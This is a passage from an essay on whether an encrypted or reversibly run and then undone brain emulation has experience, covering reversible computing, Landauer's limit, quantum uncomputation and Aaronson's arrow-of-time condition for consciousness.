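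In another toy model, *Approximate locality, black hole complementarity and overlapping qubits* (2026) finds a barrier of computational difficulty between observers inside and outside a black hole. The barrier slowly retreats late in the black hole's evaporation, revealing the interior. The paper calls these observations speculative. If they are right, this kind of concealment weakens over time, whereas nobody expects a ciphertext to become readable just because it is old.

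Gravity might also have threatened the encryption. The FHE schemes in the *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) rely on the difficulty of learning with errors, or a variant of it, in which you try to recover a secret from equations that each contain a small mistake. Physicists had noticed a possible shortcut, translating the problem into the geometry of a space with gravity and measuring an area. Wang, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Learning with errors may remain hard against quantum holographic attacks*, calculate that the methods they studied would take exponentially many measurements. This supports Taylor's assumption that physics can't break the encryption, but only against one line of attack. The result also doesn't cover someone who jumps into a black hole, because the observer they consider stays at the edge of the space.

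### What if everyone is encrypted too?

Matt Leifer, commenting on Aaronson's post, asked what would happen if we encrypted everyone who wanted to know the answer, so that Alice could tell them. Aaronson thought the significance of this might depend on whether there is consciousness inside the encryption.

Gottesman replied that the thesis would still be safe. The hard problem is decrypting the message, and Alice and her friends have learned what it says without decrypting it, which normally isn't possible. He added that cryptographers quite often discover that a definition of security doesn't mean exactly what they thought. The usual definition concerns an attacker who uses a ciphertext to produce information that is readable outside. Even if Alice printed the emails in a newspaper for the whole encrypted town, every copy would still be a ciphertext.

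Leifer's question also raises a problem for one proposed restriction on the thesis. *Constraints on physical computers in holographic spacetimes* (2023) suggests applying the thesis only when two observers can separate, meet again and compare how efficiently they computed. Suppose Bob stays outside and spends a year failing to break the encryption, while Alice has herself encrypted with the public key and reads the emails in an hour. Bob then has himself encrypted with the same key and meets her. They can now compare results, so the thesis applies, and Alice seems to have been impossibly fast. Susskind's restriction avoids this because neither of them can report to anyone outside. On Gottesman's view no restriction is needed, because encrypting herself, as Alice did, is a different task from decrypting the emails, which Bob was trying to do.

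## What does it take to run a computation reversibly and then undo it?

An ordinary computer couldn't run Ruth's hour of computation backwards at four o'clock, whether or not anyone encrypts her, because it would already have overwritten much of the information it needed, and its logic gates would have discarded more.

If an AND gate outputs 1, its inputs must have been (1, 1), but an output of 0 could have come from (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0). If the machine keeps only the output, nobody can work out which of the three it was.

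The Toffoli gate computes AND without this loss. It has three inputs and three outputs:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c XOR ab)

A Toffoli gate takes three bits, a, b and c. It leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, the third output is a AND b. Applying the gate a second time flips c back, so (1, 1, 0) becomes (1, 1, 1) and then (1, 1, 0) again. If a and b are both set to 1, the third output is NOT c. AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit, so Toffoli gates can carry out any program, given a supply of constant 0s and 1s.

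### Why losing information produces heat

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The minimum heat for each erased bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

In *Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?*, Maroney (2007) derives a general version, in which the minimum heat is kT ln 2 multiplied by the number of bits lost. If an AND gate overwrites its inputs with its output, and all four input combinations are equally likely, the inputs carry 2 bits and the output carries only 0.81. The gate therefore loses 1.19 bits and gives off at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A Toffoli gate loses no bits, so its minimum heat is zero.

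If Ruth's emulation overwrote a million billion bits every second, the minimum energy for her whole hour would be about a hundredth of a joule, roughly enough to lift a paper clip by a metre. According to Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, a standard chip uses about a million times Landauer's limit to switch a bit.

Landauer's limit only sets how much heat is unavoidable, and today's machines would heat the room during Ruth's hour even if heat had no connection to a mathematical property like logical reversibility. Some critics see no such connection, an objection that Bennett (2003) lists.

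### Bennett's method

The simplest way to make a program reversible is to save everything it would otherwise overwrite. At a million billion saved bits a second, Ruth's hour would produce a history of about 450 petabytes. Landauer pointed out that this only postpones the erasure, since somebody has to erase the history before the machine can reuse that memory.

Physicist Charles Bennett's 1973 paper *Logical Reversibility of Computation* showed how to clear the history without erasing it. This is possible because each entry in the history follows from what the program did, whereas a tape full of random data can't be cleared reversibly. The machine can run the program's steps in reverse, using up the history one entry at a time until the tape is blank. Doing this also removes the answer, so the machine first copies it onto a separate tape.

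The table shows the method for a circuit of two AND gates, which calculates (a AND b) AND c. The bit h holds the intermediate result and w holds the answer.

| Step | a, b, c | h | w | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First gate: flip h if a and b are 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second gate: flip w if h and c are 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy: flip the last bit if w is 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
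| Apply the second gate again | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Apply the first gate again | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine has to undo the second gate before the first. Otherwise h would already be back at 0 when the second gate ran again, and that gate would leave w at 1. Copying loses no information because the last bit starts at a known value, so flipping it again under the same condition would remove the copy.

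In a set of slides, Bennett compares the intermediate results to stepping stones that you lay across a river and then remove. The procedure takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary run. The memory needed to store the history is a bigger problem than the extra steps. Bennett reduced this memory first by dividing the computation into segments and then, in 1989, with a more elaborate scheme of checkpoints.

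Without the copying step, the machine ends in exactly the state it started in, as it does after Ruth's undone hour. Bennett called such a computation "completely useless" because it leaves no answer behind.

### Does a reversible computer have a direction in time?

The inverse pass is a second program that runs forward in time and removes Ruth's memories, from the most recent to the earliest. Time does not run backwards for Ruth during this pass, since the clock on the wall still goes forward and heat still flows from the machine into the room.

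A harder question is whether physics gives either program its direction. Lawrence Schulman and Stephen Hawking argued that it does. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases towards the future. They reasoned that a computer increases total entropy when it stores something in memory, so it must remember things in the order in which entropy increases. If brains work like computers in this respect, this would explain why we remember the past and not the future.

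Maroney argues that this explanation fails. He first considers playing a computation backwards, like a film. A reset, which turns both 0 and 1 into 0, then becomes an operation that turns 0 into either 0 or 1 at random. A deterministic program has no such operation. Reversible gates avoid this randomness, but running their steps in reverse order still doesn't carry out the original program. So a computation can have a direction of its own, even on a reversible machine.

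He then shows that this direction doesn't have to match the direction in which entropy increases:

1. Take any computation and build a machine that carries out the opposite of each step, in reverse order. This machine works in our universe, where entropy increases.
2. Now imagine a universe that is the time reversal of the one containing this machine. Entropy decreases there, and heat flows out of the surroundings into the machine.
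3. Reversing the reversed steps restores the original ones, so the machine in that universe carries out the original computation in its original order.

Any computation that is possible while entropy increases is therefore also possible while it decreases. Maroney adds that Landauer's limit doesn't prevent this, because its derivation assumes that entropy is increasing. In a universe where entropy decreases, the same derivation gives a maximum amount of heat instead of a minimum.

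Maroney also compares a system that gathers information about its surroundings with one that gradually loses its correlations with them. The inverse pass is an example of the second, because it removes Ruth's memory of the letter but leaves the letter in place. He finds that both processes can increase entropy equally, so thermodynamics alone gives no reason to favour the system that gathers information.

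This result shows only what is possible. It doesn't explain why every creature we know of remembers the past, which Maroney admits is puzzling. He suggests the explanation might lie in the chemistry of living things, which depends on a constant flow of energy. If our sense of time's direction has to follow entropy for a reason like this, a computer's states don't determine every aspect of conscious experience. A computational functionalist would have to say that Ruth's sense of time comes from the order of the steps in her program, regardless of how heat flows.

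### What reversible hardware can do today

Logical reversibility doesn't by itself make a chip efficient. A chip stores a 1 as electric charge, and a conventional chip dumps this charge to ground when the 1 changes to a 0. Putting the charge there also wastes ½CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance and V is the voltage.

Adiabatic circuits raise and lower the voltage gradually, so most of the charge flows back into the power supply. Thornton gives the energy lost in each change as (RC/t)CV², where R is the resistance, C is the capacitance, V is the voltage and t is the time the change takes. If t is a hundred times RC, this is a fiftieth of the conventional loss. Going slower reduces this loss further, but current also leaks for longer, and some losses don't depend on speed.

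An adiabatic circuit can return charge to the supply only if it can uncompute the bit. Thornton points out that when an adiabatic gate erases a bit, it loses the full switching energy, not just Landauer's minimum. Reversible logic is therefore useful even in chips that operate far above Landauer's limit.

Engineers have built such circuits for decades. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) counts about a dozen programmes that made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle is the inductors that store the recycled energy, and he proposes superconducting ones, so he has a stake in that diagnosis. He estimates that converting a high-end AI chip would take hundreds of inductor layers even with superconducting inductors.

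The best-known recent attempt is Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing. It combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy, which Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, describes as a first. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Ice River used about 30% less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip doing the same computation. In May, Vaire had suggested that energy use could be halved, and Kahn (2025) noted then that nobody had independently verified the company's results.

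DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" than anyone before it to a useful reversible chip, though he also saw a challenge ahead. The logic on the company's first test chip was simple, consisting of adders and shift registers (which move bits along a line), according to eeNews Europe. *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (t3n, September 2026) described Vaire as having a promising component but still needing further demonstrators.

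Thornton expects adiabatic circuits to suit repetitive calculations but doubts they will become general-purpose processors, because they save energy by running more slowly. A brain emulation might be repetitive enough, since it applies the same rules to billions of neurons, but nobody has reversible hardware near that scale.

### Four runs that leave different traces

Discussions of reversible minds often treat four different executions as if they were the same. The table compares them for Ruth's hour.

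| Execution | What the memory holds afterwards | What remains elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible run that nobody undoes | Ruth at four o'clock and the history of her hour | Heat and other physical traces |
| Run, copy the draft, undo | Ruth at three o'clock and the draft | Heat and other physical traces |
| Run and undo on a classical machine, with nothing copied | Ruth at three o'clock | Heat and other physical traces |
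| Run and undo coherently on an error-corrected quantum computer, with nothing copied | Ruth at three o'clock | Ideally, nothing that depends on what she experienced |

If nobody undoes a reversible run, it leaves a fuller record than an ordinary run, because anyone can use its history to reconstruct every moment of the toothache. So someone who thinks experience requires records has no reason to object to reversible logic itself, provided the history counts as the right kind of record.

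Copying the draft and undoing the rest leaves evidence that Ruth wrote to her brother, although no memory of writing survives in her file. The file from three o'clock also survives, and anyone could use it to calculate what Ruth would think and feel during the hour, but they could have done that before the run too. The file isn't a record of the run, because it would be the same if the run had never happened.

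Restoring the memory of a classical machine doesn't remove the traces the computation left elsewhere. The forward pass warms the air, and the inverse pass warms it again instead of taking the heat back. A circuit's energy use can depend on the data it processes, and Thornton mentions researchers who design adiabatic circuits to stop attackers from inferring data from energy use. The changing currents also emit weak radio waves, which keep travelling after the memory is restored. If the program runs faster when fewer neurons are active, its running time also reveals something about Ruth.

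In practice, nobody could reconstruct her toothache from warm air, but these traces still count as records because somebody could in principle. Undoing a run without leaving any record requires a different kind of machine.

### Why quantum computers have to uncompute

In a quantum computer, clearing away leftover data is part of getting the right answer. A quantum bit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and each alternative has an amplitude, a number whose squared magnitude is the probability of finding that alternative. Amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same result can cancel. This is called interference.

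The Hadamard gate turns a 0 into a combination in which 0 and 1 both have the amplitude 1/√2. It turns a 1 into the same combination, except that 1 has the amplitude −1/√2. If you start with 0 and apply the gate twice, two routes lead to a final 1. Their amplitudes are ½ and −½, so they cancel and the result is always 0.

Now suppose that between the two gates, the computer copies the bit into its working memory and leaves the copy there. One route to a final 1 ends with a leftover 0 and the other with a leftover 1. These are different states of the whole machine, so the amplitudes no longer cancel. The probability of a final 1 is now ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the answer is random. If the computer uncomputes the copy before the second gate, the leftover bit is 0 on both routes and the amplitudes cancel again. This is why the quantum computer in Aaronson's puzzle applies U⁻¹ after U.

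A copy of the bit outside the computer also stops the routes from cancelling. A single escaping particle of light is enough, if it ends up in one state when the bit is 0 and in a clearly different state when the bit is 1. Physicists call this spread of information about a quantum system into its surroundings decoherence.

Experimenters can therefore use interference to check for records. They could use a quantum bit to select which of two letters Ruth reads, undo the hour, and test whether the bit's two alternatives still interfere. If they interfere fully, nothing anywhere carries information about which letter she read. This check wouldn't work on a classical machine, because its surroundings constantly pick up information about its bits.

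Even a quantum run would leave evidence that the machine had been on. DeBenedictis cites measurements of Horse Ridge, a chip for controlling quantum bits, which gives off 10 to 165 milliwatts of heat depending on its activity. Error correction produces more heat, because the machine has to constantly take measurements and discard the results. With a good error-correcting code, these results reveal which errors occurred but not the protected data. Any error the code missed could still leave a trace of Ruth's hour.

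Nobody can do this yet, even for programs much simpler than a brain. Jacobs reports in *Microsoft unveils Majorana 2, a lead-based quantum chip designed with AI* that Microsoft expects to have a commercially useful quantum system by 2029, roughly the same schedule as IBM's. Microsoft's design relies on exotic particles that the company says it has observed, but some physicists are unconvinced. A machine would have to be enormously larger than these to keep a whole brain emulation coherent through an hour of running and another hour of undoing it.

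## Does experience require irreversible physical records?

A coherent quantum run of Ruth's hour can end without leaving any trace of what she felt. A living brain can't, because it gives off heat, changes its own chemistry and affects the air and light around it, and nobody could collect and reverse all these effects. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) speculated that a mind might experience nothing if somebody could manipulate and uncompute it as in the quantum run.

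That essay is mostly about free will, and specifically whether people have "Knightian freedom", meaning that no outside observer could predict their choices or even give reliable odds for them. A radioactive atom lacks this freedom because physicists can calculate its odds of decaying in the next hour. Experience is a side issue in the essay, but in his 2014 talk Aaronson turned the speculation into a condition that every conscious system would have to meet.

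### The arrow-of-time condition

On this proposal, a conscious system must constantly and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records that others can copy. This amplification must be part of how the system operates, so producing waste heat unrelated to its thinking isn't enough.

In the essay's example, a single photon changes the energy of an electron in a person's brain, which slightly alters the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the gates that control whether a neuron fires. The channel opens, the neuron fires, other neurons follow, and the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. Once they speak or move, the surrounding air and light carry information about the decision.

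Aaronson offers this as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Stars and asteroids constantly produce decoherence too, and he doesn't suggest that they are conscious. A conscious system would also have to process information in the right way, and he doesn't claim to know what that way is. He also doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer. He sees no evidence that it processes information non-classically, and the condition requires only that microscopic events sometimes affect the result.

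He admits that he has no convincing argument for the condition from first principles, and recommends it because it would resolve many puzzles at once. He also argues that it isn't an odd kind of requirement, because most people who think a program could be conscious already require a physical machine to run it, and don't believe that its mathematical existence is enough. He asks why, if we require physical existence, we shouldn't also require participation in the arrow of time.

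A computational functionalist can answer that question. Their view implies that experience requires a physical machine, because without one nothing carries out the computation, but the machine need not be irreversible, since a reversible one can carry out the same computation.

### The clean digital abstraction layer

A Geiger counter also amplifies microscopic events into lasting records, since each click begins with the decay of a single atom. To distinguish it from a brain, Aaronson introduces the idea of a clean digital abstraction layer. This is a large-scale description of a system that meets three requirements:

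- An outsider can obtain it without destroying the system.
- It predicts the system's behaviour very accurately, given what happens in the surroundings.
- Any quantum uncertainty appears in it only as random noise with known odds.

A Geiger counter has such a layer. Two counters next to identical sources click at different moments, but the same statistics describe both. A laptop has one too. You could read the voltages in its transistors, copy them to a second laptop, and get the same responses to the same inputs. The laptop also produces plenty of irreversible heat, which doesn't affect what it computes.

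We don't know whether a brain has a clean layer. Suppose tiny robots could record every connection and chemical level in someone's brain, and a computer could use this record to predict the person as well as we can predict a laptop. The brain would have a clean layer, and Aaronson says he would give up the proposal. But the prediction might also require details so small that measuring them would change them. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, so a perfect scan could be impossible even with unlimited technology.

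The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Aaronson quotes, said that nobody knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum events and how much from ordinary thermal motion. Another neuroscientist, Haim Sompolinsky, doubts that this randomness matters for thinking but agrees that current knowledge can't rule out that it does. For the essay's account of freedom to work, a quantum event would have to affect neurons within something like ten seconds, rather than a year, and without changing many other things that an outsider could measure to predict the person's choice.

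### What the condition says about the puzzle cases

Aaronson concludes that, under his assumption, the simulation in the undone quantum run isn't conscious. To reverse Ruth's hour, the computer has to keep her simulated brain from decohering, so it can't be producing irreversible records of what happens there.

The condition also deals with several older puzzles. Simulating a brain three times to guard against errors could produce three consciousnesses only if each simulation is tied to different decoherence events. A giant table of stored responses would produce no consciousness, and neither would people passing slips of paper, unless someone built these systems without a clean layer.

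Another puzzle, from cosmology, concerns Boltzmann brains, which are chance arrangements of particles in the very distant future that briefly have the same thoughts as you. If the universe lasts forever, there may be infinitely many of them, and you would seem far more likely to be one than an ordinary person. The condition avoids this conclusion because it implies that Boltzmann brains aren't conscious, since they don't take part in the arrow of time.

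These results make the condition worth considering, but they are a weak reason to believe it. Any rule that denies consciousness to strange systems will remove puzzles about them. John Searle's claim that experience requires the biology of a brain removes most of the same puzzles. Aaronson finds that claim unhelpful because it doesn't specify a physical difference between a brain and a machine that behaves identically. His own condition does, and scientists could in principle test whether that difference exists.

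### Does encryption make any difference?

Aaronson says little about the encrypted brain in the talk. He suggests that it "might no longer work", because we can't assume that the fluctuations the machine amplifies are encrypted. They would be readable and so would leak information.

In principle this leak could be small. Suppose Ruth's machine measures a fluctuation, encrypts the resulting bit with the public key and feeds it into her simulation. The operator can read the bit before the machine encrypts it, and so learn one of the random influences on Ruth's brain. But with a secure scheme, knowing one input doesn't reveal the others, and the operator still has no feasible way to find out about her toothache.

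An ordinary emulation also fails the condition, which is a more basic problem. In replies to comments on the talk, Aaronson says that every existing digital computer has a clean layer. He expects a brain emulation to discuss its own consciousness as eloquently as the original person, but anyone could run a second copy of the program and see it give the same answers to the same questions. He thinks that if this became routine, we would come to see the emulation as no more conscious than a book.

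So he rejects the assumption behind the three puzzles, and on his view encryption removes nothing that experience needs. The operator can still run the test with a second copy, because evaluating the same circuit twice on the same ciphertexts gives identical digits and doesn't require the key.

Encryption would matter only for a kind of machine that nobody has built. Aaronson imagines computers whose parts are as sensitive to microscopic fluctuations as neurons may be, so that each computer would behave slightly differently and nobody could predict a particular one well without taking it apart. He allows that such a computer might be conscious. But it couldn't run Ruth under FHE, which needs exact digits, and a machine that keeps its digits exact has a clean layer. The full condition therefore rules out every encrypted run because the run is digital, not because it is encrypted.

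Somebody who likes the arrow of time but believes in ordinary digital minds could drop the requirement about the clean layer and ask only for irreversible traces of the run. This gives different verdicts:

| Execution | Irreversible traces of the run? | Clean digital layer? | If only traces matter | Under the full condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain | Yes | Unknown | May have experience | May have experience if there is no clean layer |
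| Ordinary emulation | Yes | Yes | May have experience | No experience |
| Encrypted run | Yes | Yes | May have experience | No experience |
| Classical run, then undone | Yes, in heat and radio waves | Yes | May have experience | No experience |
| Coherent quantum run, then undone | Ideally none | Yes | No experience | No experience |

The weaker version treats encrypted and unencrypted runs alike because both give off heat, though the encrypted run does so for much longer. But this version also counts waste heat that plays no part in Ruth's thinking. Aaronson excludes such heat for a good reason, since it would be strange if having a toothache depended on the quality of the cooling system.

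### Could engineers just add some noise?

If Ruth's emulation fails because it is too predictable, engineers could connect it to a source of unpredictable events. Aaronson considers this in his essay by imagining a computer on one side of a room and a gerbil in a box on the other. The computer runs a deterministic program that can pass for a human in long conversations. Motion sensors track the gerbil, and the program uses its movements to choose between options that seem about equally good. If unpredictability is what the program lacked, the program now has it, but only while it is connected to the gerbil.

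He considers this the most serious objection aimed specifically at his account of freedom. He answers that you could replace the gerbil with another gerbil, or with a random number generator, and still be running exactly the same program, so the gerbil is part of the program's surroundings. In a brain, the source of the noise may be so mixed up with the thinking that nobody could replace it without changing the thinking too.

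He admits that this may be false. The smallest details that matter for thinking may be many times larger than those the no-cloning theorem protects. The robots could then copy everything relevant and leave out the noise, and a brain would be like the computer with its gerbil.

The answer explains why a random number generator wouldn't help Ruth meet the condition, but not why noise that nobody can separate from her thinking should make her tooth hurt.

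### One photon and a mirror

A commenter on the talk, wolfgang, raised a problem for the condition, which implies that a large quantum computer running without decoherence isn't conscious. If one photon then escapes into space and never returns, does the computer suddenly become conscious?

Aaronson answered that decoherence is only a necessary condition, so an escaping photon wouldn't by itself make anything conscious. He added that one photon carries away too little information to matter in any plausible version of the proposal.

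The second answer leaves open how much information would be enough. With a strict threshold, one more photon could sometimes make the difference after all. Another commenter, Daniel Freeman, preferred to treat the condition as a matter of degree, which Aaronson called a very fair reaction.

Wolfgang then suggested a harder case. Enough photons for consciousness leave the computer through a channel with a mirror at the end. A radioactive device sets the mirror to one of two positions with equal odds. In one position, the mirror sends the photons back, and the computer's state is fully restored. In the other, the photons escape into space forever. Is the computer conscious half the time?

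Aaronson leaned towards saying that a system is never conscious if somebody set it up so that its state could be restored, even if the photons do escape. He treats that setup as evidence that nobody is having experiences there, and compares it to copying a program. Making a copy doesn't take away the original's consciousness, but the fact that anyone could make one is evidence that the original was never conscious.

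This answer depends heavily on what "could" means. If aliens could surround the Earth with a perfect mirror, they could in principle reverse everything inside it, including us. Aaronson said that if aliens really could do this without damaging our brains, his view would be wrong, since we take ourselves to be conscious. But he expects that any real mirrors would fall apart or leak long before the state inside returned to an earlier one, and he asked his readers to check this with a calculation.

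So Ruth and a living person differ physically in how hard they would be to reverse, but that difference concerns what somebody could do to them from outside. While Ruth reads her brother's letter, the same things happen in her simulated brain whether or not anyone has the equipment to send the photons back.

### What if nothing is truly irreversible?

The basic equations of quantum mechanics are reversible. A commenter called francis argued that irreversible decoherence is therefore not fundamental and appears only because we can't control all of a system's surroundings. Aaronson agreed, and said this was why he looked to cosmology for records that nobody could undo.

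The expansion of our universe is accelerating, which creates a horizon beyond which light can never return to us. When a brain amplifies a fluctuation, some of the resulting light leaves the Earth and heads for this horizon. Since nobody can catch up with it, nobody can gather all the traces and reverse them. Aaronson suggested in his essay that something becomes a settled, large-scale fact once information about it is travelling outwards at the speed of light in this way.

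A universe can also have a boundary that reflects everything back, as in a geometry of space and time called anti-de Sitter space. Quantum alternatives inside it would separate and come back together repeatedly. Nothing would be irreversible, so by the condition nobody there could be conscious. Aaronson similarly accepts that there would be no settled facts within the solar system if a perfect mirror surrounded it. He also thinks there are probably few settled facts inside a black hole. A black hole with the mass of the sun takes about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate, so somebody outside would have plenty of time to gather most of the radiation before it spreads. This fits Kosoy's suspicion that people who fall into black holes have no experiences, though her reasons are different.

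If cosmologists discovered that our universe was closed, Aaronson would conclude that his proposal had failed, not that nobody had ever been conscious. This is a sensible response, but it also shows how confident he is that people are conscious, whatever the universe does in the end. Somebody with a toothache can be sure that it hurts without knowing any cosmology, so it is hard to see why the pain itself should depend on the cosmological horizon.

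The horizon also makes consciousness depend on the future. To be certain that a system met the condition, you might have to wait billions of years to see whether its records came back. Aaronson accepts this and thinks it is less bad than it sounds, because consciousness presumably plays no causal role in the basic laws of physics. The laws would still work forwards in time, and only our classification of systems as conscious or unconscious would depend on later events.

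That defence is harder to accept for an experience than for a classification. We can call a battle the first of a war only once we know what came afterwards, and calling it that changes nothing about the battle. But whether Ruth is in pain at half past three seems to be settled at half past three. The future would matter less if the condition depended only on whether somebody could have restored the system, as in the answer about the mirror. In the mirror case, the photons may escape for good, but Aaronson is still inclined to say the computer isn't conscious, so his two answers rely on different ideas of irreversibility.

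### Alice and her sealed room

Luke Somers, another commenter under Aaronson's talk, invented a case that separates these ideas. A quantum computer simulates a woman called Alice and a much larger room around her. Alice's thinking is irreversible from her own point of view because she constantly dumps entropy into the room. The room starts with a large supply of 0 bits. Alice takes these bits and returns a mixture of 0s and 1s, and she would die of her own waste heat if the room ran out of 0s. A separate system handles the computer's error correction.

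After Alice has been thinking for a while, a quantum coin toss decides what happens next:

1. The room releases its entropy into outer space, which makes everything she did permanently irreversible.
2. The computer reverses Alice and the room together until they are back in their starting state.

Up to the coin toss, there is only one series of events. Somers argues that it makes no sense to call Alice conscious during that time if the coin lands one way and unconscious if it lands the other.

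Aaronson's answer about the mirror would avoid the contradiction. It implies that Alice isn't conscious whichever way the coin lands, because somebody could have reversed her. But Alice is a harder case than wolfgang's computer, whose operations are all reversible unless the mirror lets the photons escape. She produces entropy as part of thinking, as a living person does. She would think the same way in a room permanently open to space, so only the wall around her room would disqualify her from being conscious.

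Somers suggests keeping the connection between consciousness and the arrow of time but making it local. On this view, Alice is conscious while her activity increases the entropy of her immediate surroundings, whatever happens to those surroundings later. People in a closed universe would therefore be conscious until they run out of places to put their waste heat, even if the universe later returns to an earlier state.

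The local version changes the verdict on Ruth. If the quantum computer simulates a room that absorbs her entropy, she meets the condition during the forward pass, even if the computer later undoes everything. In a simpler reversible machine, Bennett's history tape might serve the same purpose as the room, because it starts blank and fills up during the run. Under the local version, experience still needs an arrow of time but not permanent records, so there is no longer a simple reason to deny that an undone run contains experience.

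### Why would an unconscious Ruth complain about her tooth?

A commenter, N, pointed out that a perfect emulation of someone fascinated by consciousness would still talk about it. If the emulation isn't conscious, its reasons for claiming to be conscious are unrelated to whether it is, and the same might be true of ours.

Mitchell Porter, another commenter, replied with an analogy. If somebody used smoke machines to imitate a building fire, the fire brigade would still come, but that wouldn't show that fire plays no part in producing smoke when a building really burns. A brain emulation isn't much like a smoke machine, though, because it reproduces the process inside the brain as well as what the person says. If the emulation leaves out only microscopic noise and Ruth still complains about her tooth in the same words, it is hard to see what the noise contributed to the complaint.

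Dan Haffey proposed an experiment under the same post. Researchers would raise emulated people from childhood without ever mentioning consciousness to them, and see whether they came up with the idea themselves. Aaronson suggested dividing them into two groups. One would believe that they were ordinary humans, and the other would know that anyone could copy, predict and rewind them. He considered three outcomes:

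- Neither group takes any interest in the mystery of consciousness. This would suggest that brains have something the emulations lack.
- Both groups say much the same things about it as humans do. This would severely weaken the idea that humans are special.
- The first group talks about consciousness as we do, but the second comes to talk about it very differently. He thought this the most likely.

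Even the third outcome would be weak evidence for the condition, because it would show only that learning about copying and rewinding changes what emulated people believe about their experiences. If Ruth learned that the operator could rewind her, she might doubt that she was a unique person, but her tooth might still hurt.

Aaronson is also willing to make the condition relative to an observer. On this view, if aliens were simulating our universe and could copy, predict and reverse us, they shouldn't regard us as conscious, but we should still regard one another as conscious if we had no contact with them. There would be no further fact about who is conscious. This removes the difficulty about closed universes, since people inside one could still count one another as conscious. But it turns a question about Ruth's pain into a question about how others should treat her, and most people think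 that whether a toothache hurts doesn't depend on the observer.

### Brain recordings and the direction of time

Neuroscientists have tested a different link between consciousness and the arrow of time by recording brain activity and measuring how easily the recording can be distinguished from the same recording played backwards.

Suppose a brain moves between three patterns of activity, A, B and C. If it goes from A to B as often as from B to A, and the same is true of the other pairs, the sequence has no preferred direction. If it usually goes from A to B to C and back to A, a reversed recording looks different. A common measure of this asymmetry adds up the following quantity for every ordered pair of patterns:

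P(i→j) × log₂[P(i→j) / P(j→i)]

Here P(i→j) is the share of all steps that go from pattern i to pattern j. If three-quarters of the steps go round the cycle in one direction and a quarter in the other, with each direction's steps spread evenly over the three pairs of patterns, the total is about 0.79 bits per step. If the two directions are equally common, the total is zero. Researchers call this total "entropy production", but they calculate it from the sequence of patterns, not from the brain's heat.

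Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, applied this kind of measure to brain scans of people resting or doing tasks. The asymmetry increased with mental and physical effort. Everyone in the study was awake, so the results don't show whether the asymmetry differs between consciousness and unconsciousness.

Sanz Perl and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics as a signature of consciousness*, using recordings from electrodes on monkeys' brains during sleep and under several anaesthetics, and scans of people in deep sleep or under the anaesthetic propofol. In all these states, brain activity had a weaker preferred direction than during wakefulness.

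In *Temporal irreversibility of neural dynamics as a signature of consciousness* (2023), de la Fuente and colleagues trained neural networks to distinguish recordings of monkeys' brain activity from the same recordings played backwards. The networks were very accurate when the monkeys had been awake, and less accurate when they had been in deep sleep or under ketamine anaesthesia.

These findings may help doctors detect consciousness in patients who can't respond, but they are not evidence that experience needs irreversible records. An unconscious brain still uses energy, gives off heat and leaves irreversible traces. In these studies, conscious and unconscious brains differ in their pattern of activity, and a computer can reproduce a pattern without leaving the same physical traces.

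A simple three-state machine shows this. It always moves from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. Each state has only one possible predecessor, so the machine is logically reversible. But anyone could immediately tell whether a recording of it was playing forward or backward. The formula above gives it infinite entropy production, because the opposite steps never occur.

Ruth's emulation would likewise reproduce the asymmetry of a waking brain, since it reproduces the brain activity that the recordings measure. The simulated signal would be the same on an ordinary computer and a reversible one. It would also be the same during the forward pass of a coherent quantum run that the computer later undid, although keeping a recording of it would leave a record of her hour.

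## If a run is undone, did its experience happen once, twice or not at all?

Suppose the machine runs Ruth's hour from three to four and then spends another hour undoing it. At five o'clock her file is exactly as it was at three, and she remembers neither the toothache nor the letter. Aaronson asked what experiences such a run contains when a quantum computer applies an operation U and then its inverse, U⁻¹. There are four possible answers:

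- Once: Ruth's tooth hurts during the forward pass, and the inverse pass adds nothing.
- Twice: her tooth also hurts during the inverse pass.
- Never: she feels nothing in either pass.
- Cancelled: her tooth really does hurt during the forward pass, but when the inverse pass ends, it stops being true that it ever hurt.

People who answer "never" think that Ruth feels nothing at half past three, while people who answer "cancelled" think that she is in pain then. They agree that, as of five o'clock, there was no toothache.

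### Does the run do nothing?

One argument that the experience never happened is that applying U and then U⁻¹ returns every state to where it started, so the run as a whole computes the identity function. If the run is only a complicated way of doing nothing, it seems odd for it to contain an hour of pain.

If you walk a kilometre to a shop and then walk home, you end up where you started but have walked two kilometres. Likewise, a program can add 1 to a number a million times and then subtract 1 a million times. A programmer who only wants the result can replace it with a program that does nothing, but the replacement leaves out two million steps. Computational functionalists think experience depends on the steps.

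The identity argument also gives strange results if the operator keeps part of the output. Suppose the operator copies the first letter of Ruth's draft at four o'clock, before the machine undoes the rest. The run as a whole is no longer the identity function, because it has produced a letter that wasn't there before, so the argument no longer rules out a toothache. Whether Ruth's tooth had been hurting since three could then depend on whether the operator copied one letter at four.

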